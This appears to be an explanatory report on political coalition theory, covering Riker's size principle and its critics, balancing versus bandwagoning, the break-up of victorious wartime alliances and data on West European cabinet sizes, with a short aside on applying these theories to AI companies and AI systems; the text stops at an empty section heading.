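# Balancing, bandwagoning and the size of winning coalitions among competing powers

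## Coalitions, alliances and the two questions asked about them

When three or more parties compete and none can win alone, the outcome depends on who joins whom. Political science has two bodies of theory about that choice. Coalition theory began with the political scientist William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), which used game theory to work out how large a winning group will be. Scholars have applied it mostly to parties in legislatures and cabinets, though Riker meant it to cover wartime alliances too. Balance-of-power theory comes from international relations and concerns whether states join together against the strongest or most threatening power (balancing) or side with it (bandwagoning). The companies that build artificial intelligence and the governments competing over it now face the same choice of partners, and powerful AI systems might one day face it too.

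### Coalition, alliance, alignment

A coalition is a set of players who act together and share what they win, such as three parties in a cabinet or two firms that bid jointly for a contract. Game theorists use the word more loosely. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* defines a coalition as any nonempty subset of the players, so a single player counts as one, and so does the full set of players. This lets the theorist list every group that could form before asking which of them will. Riker's definition is more political. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) recounts that he meant a subgroup that can decide for the whole under rules that all the members accept.

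An alliance is a narrower arrangement, a commitment between states, usually written, to help each other in stated circumstances. Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, use the written commitment to distinguish a formal alliance from states that are simply allies. Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2012, sorts alliances into three grades by what their members promise. Members of a defence pact must come to each other's aid if a third party attacks. Under a neutrality or non-aggression pact, they promise only to stay out of each other's wars or not to attack one another. An entente obliges them only to consult in a crisis, so a count of alliances can include treaties that require no more than that.

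Alignment is the broadest of these words, and covers states that cooperate on security with or without a treaty. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 definitions of "alliance" in the literature and argued that treaties are a poor guide to who will fight beside whom. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany without a treaty of alliance binding all three. The United States cooperates far more on security with Taiwan, with which it has no alliance treaty, than with Thailand, a formal ally. A treaty can also outlast much of the cooperation behind it. Under President Rodrigo Duterte (2016–22), the Philippines suspended joint patrols with the United States and barred it from building arms depots on Philippine bases.

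Korolev therefore grades alignments by what the armed forces do together, from confidence-building measures at the bottom, through regular joint exercises, to a common defence policy at the top. If India held equally advanced exercises with China and the United States, he would not call it closely aligned with either. That would be nearer to hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on one of them. He also reserves "coalition" for an ad hoc wartime grouping that dissolves when its mission is over, which is much narrower than the game theorists' usage.

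### The vocabulary of games

Riker took his formal tools from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded game theory. A few of their terms recur in the rest of this report.

An n-person game can have any number of players. Coalition theory deals with games of at least three players, such as three parties bargaining over who will govern, because when there are only two, neither has anyone to join against the other.

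A game is zero-sum when the gains and losses of all the players cancel out. Suppose three people each put 30 into a pot and any two of them can vote to take the whole 90. The two winners together gain the 30 that the third player loses.

The characteristic function, v(S), gives the value that each possible coalition S can secure for itself, whatever the outsiders do. In the pot game, v is −30 for a player alone, +30 for any pair and 0 for all three together, since a coalition of everybody has no one to take from. In a zero-sum game, the value of a coalition is the negative of the value of the players outside it. The function does not specify how the members split what they get.

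A side payment is anything of value that one coalition member gives another to secure cooperation, as when one player in the pot game offers a second player 50 of the 90 for a vote. It can be money or something else, such as a ministry. Riker also counted the threat of reprisal as a side payment. According to Damiani, the game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript, objected that a threat belongs to a player's strategy. Shubik was surely right, since a threat transfers nothing to anyone.

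On the face of it, little of politics is zero-sum, since both sides can gain from trade or be ruined by war. Riker granted that people usually consent to stay in a political system even when they lose particular decisions, which suggests that they get something out of it. He defended the zero-sum assumption for elections and votes, where one side wins and another loses, and for situations that the players experience as pure conflict. Shubik thought that much of the analysis would still hold without the assumption.

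### Anarchy and the number of great powers

Parties in a parliament bargain under a constitution that fixes what counts as a majority. States have no equivalent, and no court will make an ally keep its word. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, draws the usual conclusion that no state can rely solely on the goodwill of the others, so each has to find the means to defend itself. It can build up its own forces, which scholars call internal balancing. It can also look for allies and try to divide its adversaries, which they call external balancing.

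How much allies matter depends on the system's polarity, which is the number of great powers, the states in the top rank of military strength. Modern Europe was multipolar for centuries, with several great powers, and one of them changing sides could decide a war. McCallion lists the would-be hegemons (powers aiming to dominate all the others) that opposing coalitions eventually defeated there: the Habsburgs, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, and Imperial and Nazi Germany. The Cold War was bipolar. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for friends all over the world, but there was no third great power that could tip the balance by joining one of them, so what each built at home generally mattered more than its allies.

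Scholars disagree about how other states will respond in a unipolar system, which has only one great power. Some hold that once a hegemon has established itself, weaker states have no choice but to bandwagon, which adds to the hegemon's power and delays any counterweight for the foreseeable future. McCallion argues instead that capable states will eventually balance against it. He has a stake in this dispute because he wants the United States to give up the pursuit of primacy, and his case is weaker if other states will bandwagon.

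### Two questions

The first question about any winning coalition is how many partners the winner takes. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that politicians want above all to hold office and therefore gather as much support as they can. William Riker countered with the size principle, which holds that they take no more partners than they need because each one has a claim on the winnings. *William Harrison Riker*, a memoir by his colleagues Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), traces a vast literature on coalitions and the stability of governments to this disagreement.

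The other question is whether the remaining players join against the strongest or with it. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they join against it to protect themselves, because a power that can dominate everyone can also dominate its allies. The argument for joining it is that the strongest side is often the most likely to win and may reward them well for their help.

The stakes differ between coalitions and alliances. A party that stays out of the cabinet loses some ministries but can try again at the next election, whereas a state on the losing side may lose its independence and with it any chance to try again. The same choice of partner can therefore have quite different motives.

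### Three players with strengths of 4, 3 and 2

Suppose three powers, A, B and C, have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition needs a combined strength of at least 5 to win. No power can win alone, but any two can win together. Each pair is a minimal winning coalition, meaning that it would no longer win if either member left. All three together would be an oversized coalition, since it could lose any one member and still win. B and C, with a combined strength of exactly 5, form the smallest winning coalition, which is the minimal winning coalition with the least total strength.

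Suppose that partners divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their strengths. B would get 60 with C but only about 43 with A. C would get 40 with B but only about 33 with A. A would also prefer C as a partner, but C gets more with B. A theory based on size therefore predicts that B and C will ally. Balancing theory predicts the same alliance for a different reason, which is that A is the strongest and B and C combine to keep A from dominating them. C would be bandwagoning if it joined A instead.

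This result depends heavily on the assumption of proportional shares. The characteristic function does not include the players' strengths. A player alone is worth 0, and any pair, or all three together, is worth 100. Each player belongs to two of the three winning pairs, so on paper A has as much bargaining power as C, and A could always ask for less. If B and C have agreed on 60 and 40, A can offer C 45 and keep 55, which leaves both A and C better off. B, now with nothing, can offer A 58 and keep 42. The bargaining never settles, because a division is safe from such offers only if every pair already holds the full 100 between its two members. The three pairs would then have to total 300, but that sum counts each player twice, so it can be only 200, twice the prize.

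People who play the game do favour B and C, though. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) cast participants as landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres, facing a developer who would pay €100,000 for at least 5 acres. Each player sent one offer, saw all the offers and picked one, and a deal closed when two players picked the same one. Players earned real bonuses in proportion to their share. The researchers ran the game with 52 groups of students in a laboratory and 80 groups online.

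| Pair | Combined strength | Proportional split of 100 | Deals in the laboratory | Deals online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 57 and 43 | 2 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 67 and 33 | 15 | 22 |
| B and C | 5 | 60 and 40 | 35 | 52 |

The strongest player, A, got into only about a third of the deals in both experiments, partly because its opening demands were high, averaging about 60 of the 100. In the laboratory, A got into 9 deals out of 15 when it offered better terms than B, but only 7 out of 26 when B's terms were better. Expectations also mattered, since 55 of the 61 people who played C in the laboratory sent their first offer to B before they had seen what A would ask. The final splits were closer to even than the proportional rule implies. In deals with C, B took about 57 in the laboratory and 55 online, while A took about 54 or 55, well below the 67 the rule gives it.

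The pattern varies with the conditions of bargaining. In *Strength‐is‐weakness* (Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues, 2023), 915 groups played with the same strengths, and the strongest player joined the coalition less often when resources were assigned by chance than when players had earned them or when the prize grew with the resources. So it matters whether the other players think that strength gives a player a legitimate claim. Practice may matter too, since in earlier studies the mix of coalitions shifted considerably as the same people played repeatedly.

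None of this tests balancing, because the player with 4 acres could do nothing to the other two once the game was over. Nobody had a reason to be afraid, and B and C allied for money. Even if every group had produced that pair, the result could not have distinguished between the two theories, because both predict it.

With four or more players, the smallest winning coalition can differ from the one balancing would produce. If their strengths are 5, 3, 3 and 2 and a coalition needs 7 to win, the smallest winning coalition is the strongest player plus the weakest, whereas balancing would unite the three weaker players against the strongest.

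### What has to hold for companies and AI systems

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, defended his theory of states in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* against critics who thought it obsolete. He conceded that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it was designed for have changed. Applying these theories to companies or AI systems requires more justification than applying them to states, starting with an account of who the players are.

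How the players are counted can change both the smallest winning coalition and which player is strongest. A state can be counted as one player because its government can commit it to one side. A company's board can do the same, although two companies with the same dominant investor may not be independent players. AI systems are harder to count because a thousand copies of one model might act as a single player, as a thousand, or as groups divided by whose instructions they follow.

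Winning also has to be defined. In the example it means getting 5 out of 9, and in most parliaments it means holding a majority of seats. A firm that outsells a rival has not won in this sense, because the rival can still make money. Winning a contract that only one group of bidders can get comes closer, as does winning a vote in a body that sets technical standards. For AI systems, somebody would have to specify the threshold. It could be enough votes to settle a decision that several systems share, or enough control over computing power that the others cannot take it back.

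There also has to be something to divide, such as ministries, territory, revenue or computing power, where what one partner takes another goes without. If a coalition forms to produce a safety technique that a company publishes for everyone to use, it has no reason to stay small, because an extra member takes nothing from the rest. Balancing also requires that the players have something to lose to the strongest. We can usually assume that states meet both conditions, but whether an AI system does depends on what it is trying to get. If it has no use for anything a partner could hand over or a rival could take away, neither theory yields a prediction about it.

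## Riker's argument that winning coalitions should be no larger than needed

According to *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, Riker's size principle, as he worded it in 1962, is that only minimum winning coalitions occur in a zero-sum game with any number of players, provided that the rules permit side payments and the players are rational and have perfect information. When all the players have equal weight, as in most of what follows, a minimum winning coalition is a bare majority.

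Under the zero-sum condition, a coalition of everybody has nothing to share, as in the pot game. Side payments let the members bargain over who gets how much. With perfect information, a leader knows when the coalition is big enough and doesn't need extra members in reserve. Riker's idea of rationality was fairly modest. He thought that a rational politician wants to win, but he claimed only that some people choose the larger payoff and that elections, markets and wars reward those who do.

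Riker concluded from the theorem that when a real political situation resembles such a game, people build coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win.

### From the characteristic function to a bare majority

Riker began with the range of values that von Neumann and Morgenstern had worked out for any coalition. If the n players are interchangeable, a coalition's value depends only on its size. The range also depends on γ, the loss that everybody else can inflict on a player who stands alone. A coalition of p players is worth at least −pγ, because its members could do that well separately. It is worth at most (n − p)γ, because it can take only from the n − p outsiders, and none of them need lose more than γ. This upper limit falls by γ with every recruit, because there is one fewer outsider to take from. A coalition of all but one player is worth exactly γ, and a coalition of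 everyone is worth nothing.

Riker then considered how the value of a coalition changes as it grows, looking only at coalitions that already have a majority. If the value falls throughout, the members do best at the smallest winning size. If it stays level for a while, a bare majority is again best, because a larger coalition divides the same winnings among more people. The argument is weaker if the value rises before it falls, because it then rules out only sizes beyond the peak, which may be well above a bare majority. Riker (1977) noted in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* that his 1973 textbook with Peter Ordeshook covered rising values with an argument they called organisational rather than mathematical.

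In each case Riker asked whether the members had a better alternative immediately available. If they did, he called the coalition unrealizable. He considered a coalition with a surplus member unrealizable because the others could expel that member and have more to share.

Scholars debating this reasoning in the 1970s repeatedly used the same small example. It has five equal players, A to E, any three of whom form a majority. A coalition of three wins 30 from the other two players, a coalition of four wins 20 from the one left out, and a coalition of all five wins 0.

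| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D against E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| A, B and C against D and E | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| A, B, C and D, with D paying 6 to each partner | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |

A five-player game illustrates Riker's size principle. If all five players start in one coalition, any four of them gain 5 each by dropping the fifth. Any three of those four then gain another 5 each by dropping the fourth, who goes from winning 5 to losing 15. The coalition shrinks no further, because two players are a minority and together lose 30.

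### Can the fourth player pay to stay?

The last row of the table shows the objection that Robert Butterworth, then at Princeton, raised in 1971. D loses 20 points if expelled, while A, B and C gain only 5 each, so D can offer them more than that to let it stay. If D gives each of them 6, they end up with 11 apiece instead of the 10 they would have without D, and D ends up with −13 instead of −15. All four prefer this to the bare majority, so the winning coalition keeps a member it does not need.

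Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, replaced Riker's principle with a limit on how many players can gain, though the coalition may be larger than that number. In the example, only three players gain, whether or not D pays to stay. Butterworth's principle also explains why a player would remain in a winning coalition at a loss, which Riker's cannot.

Riker answered in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, in a short *Comment on Butterworth* (1971). According to Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Riker's main point was that payoffs of 11, 11 and 11 add up to 33, but a three-player coalition is worth 30 under the rules of the game.

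This is half right. In a zero-sum game, A, B and C can guarantee themselves 30 points, and they can get no more than that if D and E cooperate. They get 33 in Butterworth's example only because D abandons E to reduce its own loss by 2 points, which raises E's loss from 15 to 20. The rules allow this, but E has good reason to offer D better terms to return. D and E lose 33 between them under Butterworth's arrangement and could hold the loss to 30 by cooperating. If D took −12, say, and E −18, both would be better off.

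E could also try to lure away some of the winners. In *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder to Butterworth, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle calculated that E has 30 points to bargain with: the 20 it would otherwise lose and the 10 it would earn as one of three winners. E could use these to raise two of the winners from 10 points to nearly 25 each. Riker's bare majority is no safer than Butterworth's coalition of four, however, because D or E can offer A and B 12 each to drop C. As with the three landowners in the previous section, some players can always be offered a better deal.

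### Shepsle's test and McKelvey and Smith's proof

Shepsle, who had trained in Riker's department at Rochester, thought that both men had argued about which coalition was in equilibrium without saying what they meant by equilibrium. Game theorists define it with a solution concept, a rule for deciding which divisions of the winnings count as stable. Shepsle (1974) argued in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* that the question of coalition size makes sense only after someone has chosen a solution concept.

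The obvious candidate was von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set, which Riker had endorsed but never used in his proof. One division beats another if some coalition can secure the first and all its members prefer it. No division in a stable set beats another in the set, and every division outside the set is beaten by at least one inside it. In the five-player game, the set Shepsle used gives three players 10 each and lets the other two share a loss of 30 in any way, provided neither loses more than 20. Nobody gets more than 10 in any of these divisions, so only the two losers could gain by moving from one to another, and two players cannot win. Butterworth's division is not in the set, because D and E can beat it by cooperating.

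The stable set, the solution that Riker borrowed, specifies each player's payoff but not who belongs to the coalition or how large it is, so this result supports Riker less than it appears to. For example, the division (10, 10, 10, −10, −20) is in the set. A, B and C could produce it as a coalition of three, but so could A, B, C and D as a coalition of four, since their payoffs add up to exactly the 20 that four players can win.

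So Shepsle added a test adapted from the bargaining set, a solution concept that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had published in 1964. A division passes the test if every objection to it can be countered. One player objects to another by proposing a coalition that excludes the second player, gives the objector more than they have now and gives its other members at least as much as they have now. The second player can counter by proposing a coalition that excludes the objector, gives every member at least what they have now and matches the objector's offer to any member who received one.

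Suppose that A, B, C and D split their 20 equally, taking 5 each. A objects to D by proposing that A, B and C take 10 each. D counters by proposing that B, C and D take 10 each. B and C do as well as under A's plan, so the objection fails, even though three players do not need a fourth.

Among the divisions in the stable set, Shepsle found that only one pattern passed his test, with three winners sharing the gains equally and two losers sharing the losses equally. This again matches the size principle, though he had worked out only the five-player game. He thought that some forces drive winning coalitions towards the minimum size but do not keep them there.

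Richard McKelvey, who had been Riker's doctoral student, and Richard Smith agreed with Shepsle's general approach but thought he had made two technical errors. Shepsle had assumed that any outcome that passes the objection test also lies in the stable set, which is true only under certain conditions. For example, the equal split of 20 among four players passes the test when players can object only to their partners, but it lies outside the set. Shepsle had also let players object to people outside their own coalition, which Aumann and Maschler's theory does not allow.

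Their own proof, in a 1975 paper, is much simpler. They required a coalition to be coalitionally rational, meaning that every group inside it must receive at least what that group could win by itself. Four players with 20 to share cannot meet this requirement, however they divide it. On average, a trio drawn from the four holds three-quarters of the total, or 15, but any trio could win 30 alone, so at least one trio will want to leave. In Butterworth's arrangement, A, B and D hold only 9 between them, so D would do better to spend its money on getting rid of C.

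McKelvey and Smith proved two general results. In symmetric games, where only size matters, every coalitionally rational winning coalition is minimal if the game has decreasing returns to scale, meaning that a recruit to a bare majority adds less than the share each existing member is already getting. The total may still rise. If three players won 30 and four won 36, the fourth would add 6 to a coalition whose members had 10 each, so some three of the four would do better by themselves. In simple games, where a coalition either wins or does not, a coalitionally rational winning coalition is either minimal or includes people who would do just as well outside it.

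In his rejoinder, Shepsle had already credited McKelvey with noticing that the principle follows immediately once every subset of a coalition must get its value. The proof is unsatisfying because this assumption is very close to the conclusion and covers only threats from inside the coalition. A winning coalition of three meets the assumption because no two of its members can win by themselves, although an outsider can still tempt two of them away. Damiani suspects that the result's apparent simplicity is part of why the paper remained a Carnegie Mellon working paper. Riker did take up the bargaining set in his 1977 note, and thanked Smith for pointing out its relevance.

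### Where the principle holds

Two other critics asked the more practical question of how D could have anything to offer. Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, found that larger coalitions can form whenever the losers gain by combining among themselves. They do in the five-player game, where a player alone loses 20, so two separate losers would lose 40, but D and E together lose only 30. When D deserts, E loses the benefit of combining with D, and that loss provides the money for D's bribe.

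D would gain nothing by bribing its way into the coalition if three players together won 40 instead of 30. D and E would then lose 20 each, whether they cooperated or not. To keep A, B and C as well off as they would be without D, D would have to leave them all 40. A coalition of four wins only 20 in total, so D would end up with −20, the same as it would get outside.

The altered game is the pot game with five people who each put in 20. Three winners gain 40 between them, four gain 20 and five gain nothing, while each loser loses only the 20 staked. So the size principle fits the division of a fixed prize, such as the ministries in a cabinet, since opposition parties get none whether or not they work together. It fits war much less well, because losers who fight side by side usually lose less than losers who fight alone.

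Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, reached much the same condition but drew a harsher conclusion. For symmetric games, Riker's argument guarantees a minimum winning coalition only if every member of every losing coalition does as badly as it would alone. Hardin called such games supersymmetric and thought them a very restricted class. He also gave a sharper version of the bribe. If four players divide 50 as (26, 26, 26, −28), the first three together hold 78, more than they could win without the fourth, so evicting it would leave them worse off.

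Hardin's condition and McKelvey and Smith's theorem are compatible. Hardin asked whether the three who profit from D's payments would expel D, and often they would not. McKelvey and Smith also let D conspire with two of the three against the third. The better description depends on how freely members can plot with one another, which varies from one parliament or alliance to the next.

Hardin examined votes in the United States House of Representatives that another scholar had cited in Riker's favour. He estimated the average winning side at about 74 per cent, and more than a fifth of the votes were nearly unanimous. He inferred that the House does not usually play the kind of game that Riker described. This seems right, since many bills have almost no losers, but a finding about the House does not refute the theorem.

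Much of Riker's argument survives these objections. When the prize is fixed and a majority can keep the rest from sharing it, surplus partners take more than they contribute. When losers can help one another, Butterworth's ceiling is the safer prediction. It is then more useful to count only the members who gain, because a weak party that pays for protection may belong to a winning coalition without gaining from it.

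In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn also arrived at the principle, using a model of bargaining in a legislature. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, a new proposer is chosen at random. Suppose that five members, all equally likely to be chosen and unconcerned about delay, have 100 to divide and may not amend the proposal. Each can expect 20 on average from another round, so the proposer offers 20 each to two colleagues, keeps 60 and gives the others nothing. The coalition is a bare majority because winning another vote would reduce the proposer's share, and the proposal can pass without it. Where members may offer amendments, a proposer may give shares to extra members so that the next person to speak is less likely to be someone left out. Unlike Riker's theorem, this model includes the rules for making offers, so it can predict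 different coalition sizes under different rules.

### What uncertain players do

Riker recognized that leaders seldom have perfect information, and he expected them to build larger coalitions when they are unsure. In his example, two loyal blocs of 48 voters compete for five independents, and each bloc needs three of them to reach a majority of 51. Neither bloc can see which independents have accepted the other's offers. A bloc that pays exactly three loses the vote if one of them defects, so the bloc with more money is better off making offers to four or five. Riker's general hypothesis, known as the information effect, is that the worse the information, the further coalitions will exceed the minimum size.

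*Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* points out that Riker never explained why the richer bloc should approach a fourth independent when it could use the same money to make three of them a better offer. Later work supplies a reason in a somewhat different setting. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2023), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, modelled a buyer who wants a committee to pass a proposal but does not know how much each member would mind its passing. To guarantee passage at the lowest cost when members vote at the same time, the buyer has to bribe at least 50 per cent more members than the number of votes required, or at least 77 members for a threshold of 51 votes. If the members' feelings vary enough, the cheapest way to guarantee passage is to bribe everyone.

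Uncertainty about preferences is enough to produce a surplus of coalition members, even when the leader buying their support has no competitor. A leader whose rival can bribe members away has another reason to want a surplus.

Riker applied the information effect to critical elections, the periods when American voters formed new alignments. He suggested that these were times when politicians lost track of how many supporters they had. He also addressed a puzzle in Downs's theory, which holds that parties gain votes by being vague, although voters need clear positions to choose rationally. Riker argued that if parties want only enough votes to win, they have reason to be vague only on issues where they cannot tell what the voters concerned will do.

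The information effect makes the size principle hard to test, because a defender can explain almost any oversized coalition by saying that its leaders must have been unsure they had enough support. Riker saw this problem, so he looked at cases in which the leaders could not have been in doubt because nearly everybody was already on their side. If such leaders made strenuous efforts to shed members, he would count that as evidence for the principle, and if they did not, as evidence against it.

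### Do overwhelming coalitions break up?

Riker's first cases were American. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party all but vanished, which left the Democratic-Republicans with hardly any opposition, and they soon split into factions. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, nearly everybody claimed to support him. In Riker's account, his party had so many conflicting interests that it could satisfy none of them, and Jackson picked fights and drove people out until he had a smaller party that could act.

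Riker also analysed the 1824 election, which Jackson lost. No candidate won a majority of the electoral college, so the House of Representatives chose the president early in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams had 9 states at the decisive stage, Jackson 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 4 each. Clay was no longer eligible, but he could deliver his states to another candidate. He delivered them to Adams, who then had exactly the 13 he needed and made Clay secretary of state. This fits Riker's argument, but Clay was also hostile to Jackson and differed with him politically, so he might well have backed Adams even if their combined total had not been exactly 13.

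Riker drew some of his evidence from total wars. During the war, the winning coalition may be no larger than it needs to be. Victory then removes the loser, leaving the winners in a coalition of everyone who remains, which is worth nothing in a zero-sum game. Riker reasoned that if the winners keep treating their situation as zero-sum, as they did during the war, they will begin to quarrel. He thought this had happened after 1815, 1918 and 1945, and concluded that coalitions that win total wars do not last long.

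In *Victims of Success*, the political scientist James Davis tested this claim and the related claim that allies start balancing against each other after a victory. He asked whether the allies really fell out and, if they did, whether the cause was fear of one another or a dispute over the spoils. He also considered other explanations. An alliance may end because it has achieved its purpose, or because it has no institutions to give it a new one. A revolution may bring in a government that repudiates its predecessor's commitments. Ideological differences may matter more once the common enemy has gone, or the victors may disagree about the principles of the new order.

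The settlement of 1815 counts against Riker's size principle. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain renewed their alliance in November of that year, after Napoleon's final defeat. They left France largely intact and in 1818 admitted it as a fifth member. The resulting Concert of Europe lasted in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. A coalition that had already won made itself larger, the opposite of what the principle predicts. The explanation that the alliance had served its purpose fails here too, because the victors gave it a new one, preventing another general war. All of them stood to gain from that, so the game was not zero-sum.

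Riker's best evidence from the period comes from January 1815, when Napoleon was in exile and the powers were disputing the future of Poland and Saxony. Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their own allies, Russia and Prussia. For a few weeks the coalition was close to breaking up. But the powers reached a compromise before Napoleon escaped from Elba, and the November alliance came after the quarrel.

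Russia left the winning coalition of the First World War before the victory because of the Bolshevik revolution, not a dispute over dividing the winnings. Britain and France did argue bitterly about how much Germany should pay, and in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to collect. If Britain had regarded France as its new rival, it would have had good reason to oppose the occupation, but it did not intervene. The Dawes Plan of 1924 temporarily settled the payments, and in the Locarno agreements of 1925 Germany accepted its border with France. Davis concludes that Britain and France always agreed on containing Germany and disagreed only about how to do it.

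The coalition that won the First World War did not hold together after its victory. The United States left when the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, although nobody had pushed the Americans out in order to have more to share. Italy fits Riker's argument better. Its prime minister walked out of the peace conference in April 1919 because the other leaders would not give him the territory he wanted on the Adriatic.

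Only the break-up after 1945 looks much like what Riker described, and Davis doubts even that. The victors did divide the spoils, including Germany, and early in 1945 Roosevelt was still offering Stalin gains in East Asia in return for joining the war against Japan. But Davis thinks the decisive quarrel was over Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in eastern Europe, and he asks whether there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been an established liberal democracy. That question can't be tested, and Davis's explanation is hard to separate from Riker's because installing communist governments was also Stalin's way of keeping the territory. Still, Riker's theory doesn't include the fact that the Soviet Union and the United States each had an ideology to defend and a continent to organise.

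Riker had said that his argument would be supported if winners expelled a surplus partner so that each could have a larger share, but none of the three cases shows this. A better example appears in neither his list nor Davis's, which covers only coalitions of great powers. In 1912 and 1913 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro together drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its remaining European territory. Within weeks of the peace treaty, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over the division of Macedonia. The allies had fought for land, and any land that one of them took was unavailable to the others.

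## What the sizes of cabinets show

Ministries are a fixed prize, like the land that the Balkan allies fought over, but cabinets are much easier to study than wars. In a parliamentary system the constitution defines winning, since a majority of the chamber can vote a cabinet out. Election results give each party's exact weight, and anyone can count the ministries. There are also many cases, since coalitions made up 68.3 per cent of West European governments between 1945 and 2019 (Bräuninger and Debus 2024, *Theorie und Empirie der Vergleichenden Koalitionsforschung*). Dividing ministries is also the kind of contest that suits Riker's size principle best, so if the principle does badly here, its defenders can't easily blame the setting.

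### How often cabinets are the predicted size

In *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, Improta (2023) classified 698 cabinets from 20 countries between 1945 and 2021, starting in the 1970s for Spain, Portugal and Greece. He counted a party as a member only if it held ministries, and determined majorities by seats in the lower house.

| Type of cabinet | Share of the 698 |
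|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| One party with a majority | 16.5% |
| One party without a majority | 13.4% |
| Coalition without a majority | 10.5% |

Improta concludes that the evidence does not support Riker, since oversized coalitions were slightly more common than minimal winning ones. That seems too harsh, because a party governing alone with a majority is also a minimal winning coalition, with one member. Including those cabinets raises the minimal winning share to 45 per cent. If they are excluded because the winner needed no partner, minimal winning coalitions make up 34 per cent of the rest, oversized coalitions 37 per cent and minority cabinets 29 per cent.

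Counting cabinets also gives the most weight to the countries where they fall most often. France, Italy and Finland supply 205 of the 698 cabinets, and Germany only 23. Oversized coalitions are the most common type in France, and Tuttnauer's *Supersize me* describes them as the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel. Other samples fit Riker's theory better. Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu's *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation* found that 143 of the 329 governments in a data set compiled by other scholars, or 43 per cent, were minimal winning coalitions. Crombez's *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (1994) covered only parliaments where no party had a majority. Almost a quarter of their post-war governments were oversized and more than a third were minority governments, so roughly 40 per cent were minimal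 winning coalitions.

The share of cabinets that are minimal winning coalitions varies far more between countries than between samples. It is almost 80 per cent in Austria and Germany and about 60 per cent in Iceland. Improta found none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. Malta's two big parties rarely need partners, because one of them normally wins a majority. Spain had no national coalition of any kind until 2020. Of the three, only Switzerland, where the main parties share the government under a standing formula, clearly contradicts Riker's prediction.

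Oversized coalitions were about as common as minimal winning ones between 1945 and 1969, but more common between 1970 and 1989 and again after 2008. Improta suggests that parties want more partners in hard economic times to spread the blame. That may be right, but other conditions also changed between those periods.

A minimal winning coalition need not be the smallest one available. After the German election of 2005, a majority required 308 of the 614 seats. The Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Greens could have governed with 327. Instead the Social Democrats joined the Christian Democrats in a cabinet with 448 seats. It was a minimal winning coalition, because neither partner had a majority without the other, but it had 140 seats more than it needed. Before the election, the Social Democrats had ruled out governing with the Left Party. Such promises are common, and *Coalition dynamics*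 (Müller, Bäck and Hellström 2023) reviews research which has found that they affect which cabinets form.

### Parties that stand next to each other

The Social Democrats' refusal is hard to explain if parties want only ministries. Robert Axelrod's *Conflict of Interest* (1970) brought in policy by assuming that parties prefer to govern with their ideological neighbours. It predicted that they would form a "minimal connected winning coalition". A coalition is connected if its members are next to each other on a left–right scale. It is minimal if it has no more parties than it needs to be both connected and winning.

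Suppose that parties A, B, C and D stand from left to right with 30, 10, 25 and 35 of the 100 seats. A and C, with 55 seats, are the smallest winning coalition, so Riker would expect them to govern. Axelrod would add B, which stands between them. A, B and C have 65 seats, and although they could do without B's 10, dropping B would leave a gap. C and D are also a minimal connected winning coalition, since they are neighbours with a total of 60 seats. Axelrod's theory therefore allows either cabinet.

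In his 1973 version, Abram de Swaan chose among the minimal connected winning coalitions by predicting the one with the smallest ideological range, meaning the distance between its two outermost members. If A, B, C and D stand at 2, 3, 5 and 9 on a ten-point scale, A, B and C span 3 points and C and D span 4, so the first three should govern. If D moves to 7, C and D span only 2 points and should govern instead. De Swaan's more precise prediction requires reliable distances between parties, while Axelrod's theory requires only their order.

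A and C have no obvious reason to give ministries to B, whose seats they don't need. The political scientist Bingham Powell offered one reason, which Crombez summarises. If A has to govern with the more distant C, bringing in B pulls the cabinet's policy back towards A. This gives A a reason to include B, but it doesn't give C one.

In the example, four parties can form 15 cabinets, counting single-party ones. Seven of these have no majority, five are oversized and three are minimal winning, so a cabinet picked at random would be minimal winning one time in five. Without B, whose seats never decide whether a cabinet has a majority, the figure would be three times in seven. Most West European parliaments have more than four parties, several of them as dispensable as B. Riker's 34 per cent is therefore probably well above what chance would produce, though it is a poor result for a theory that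 predicted only minimal winning cabinets.

### Governing without a majority

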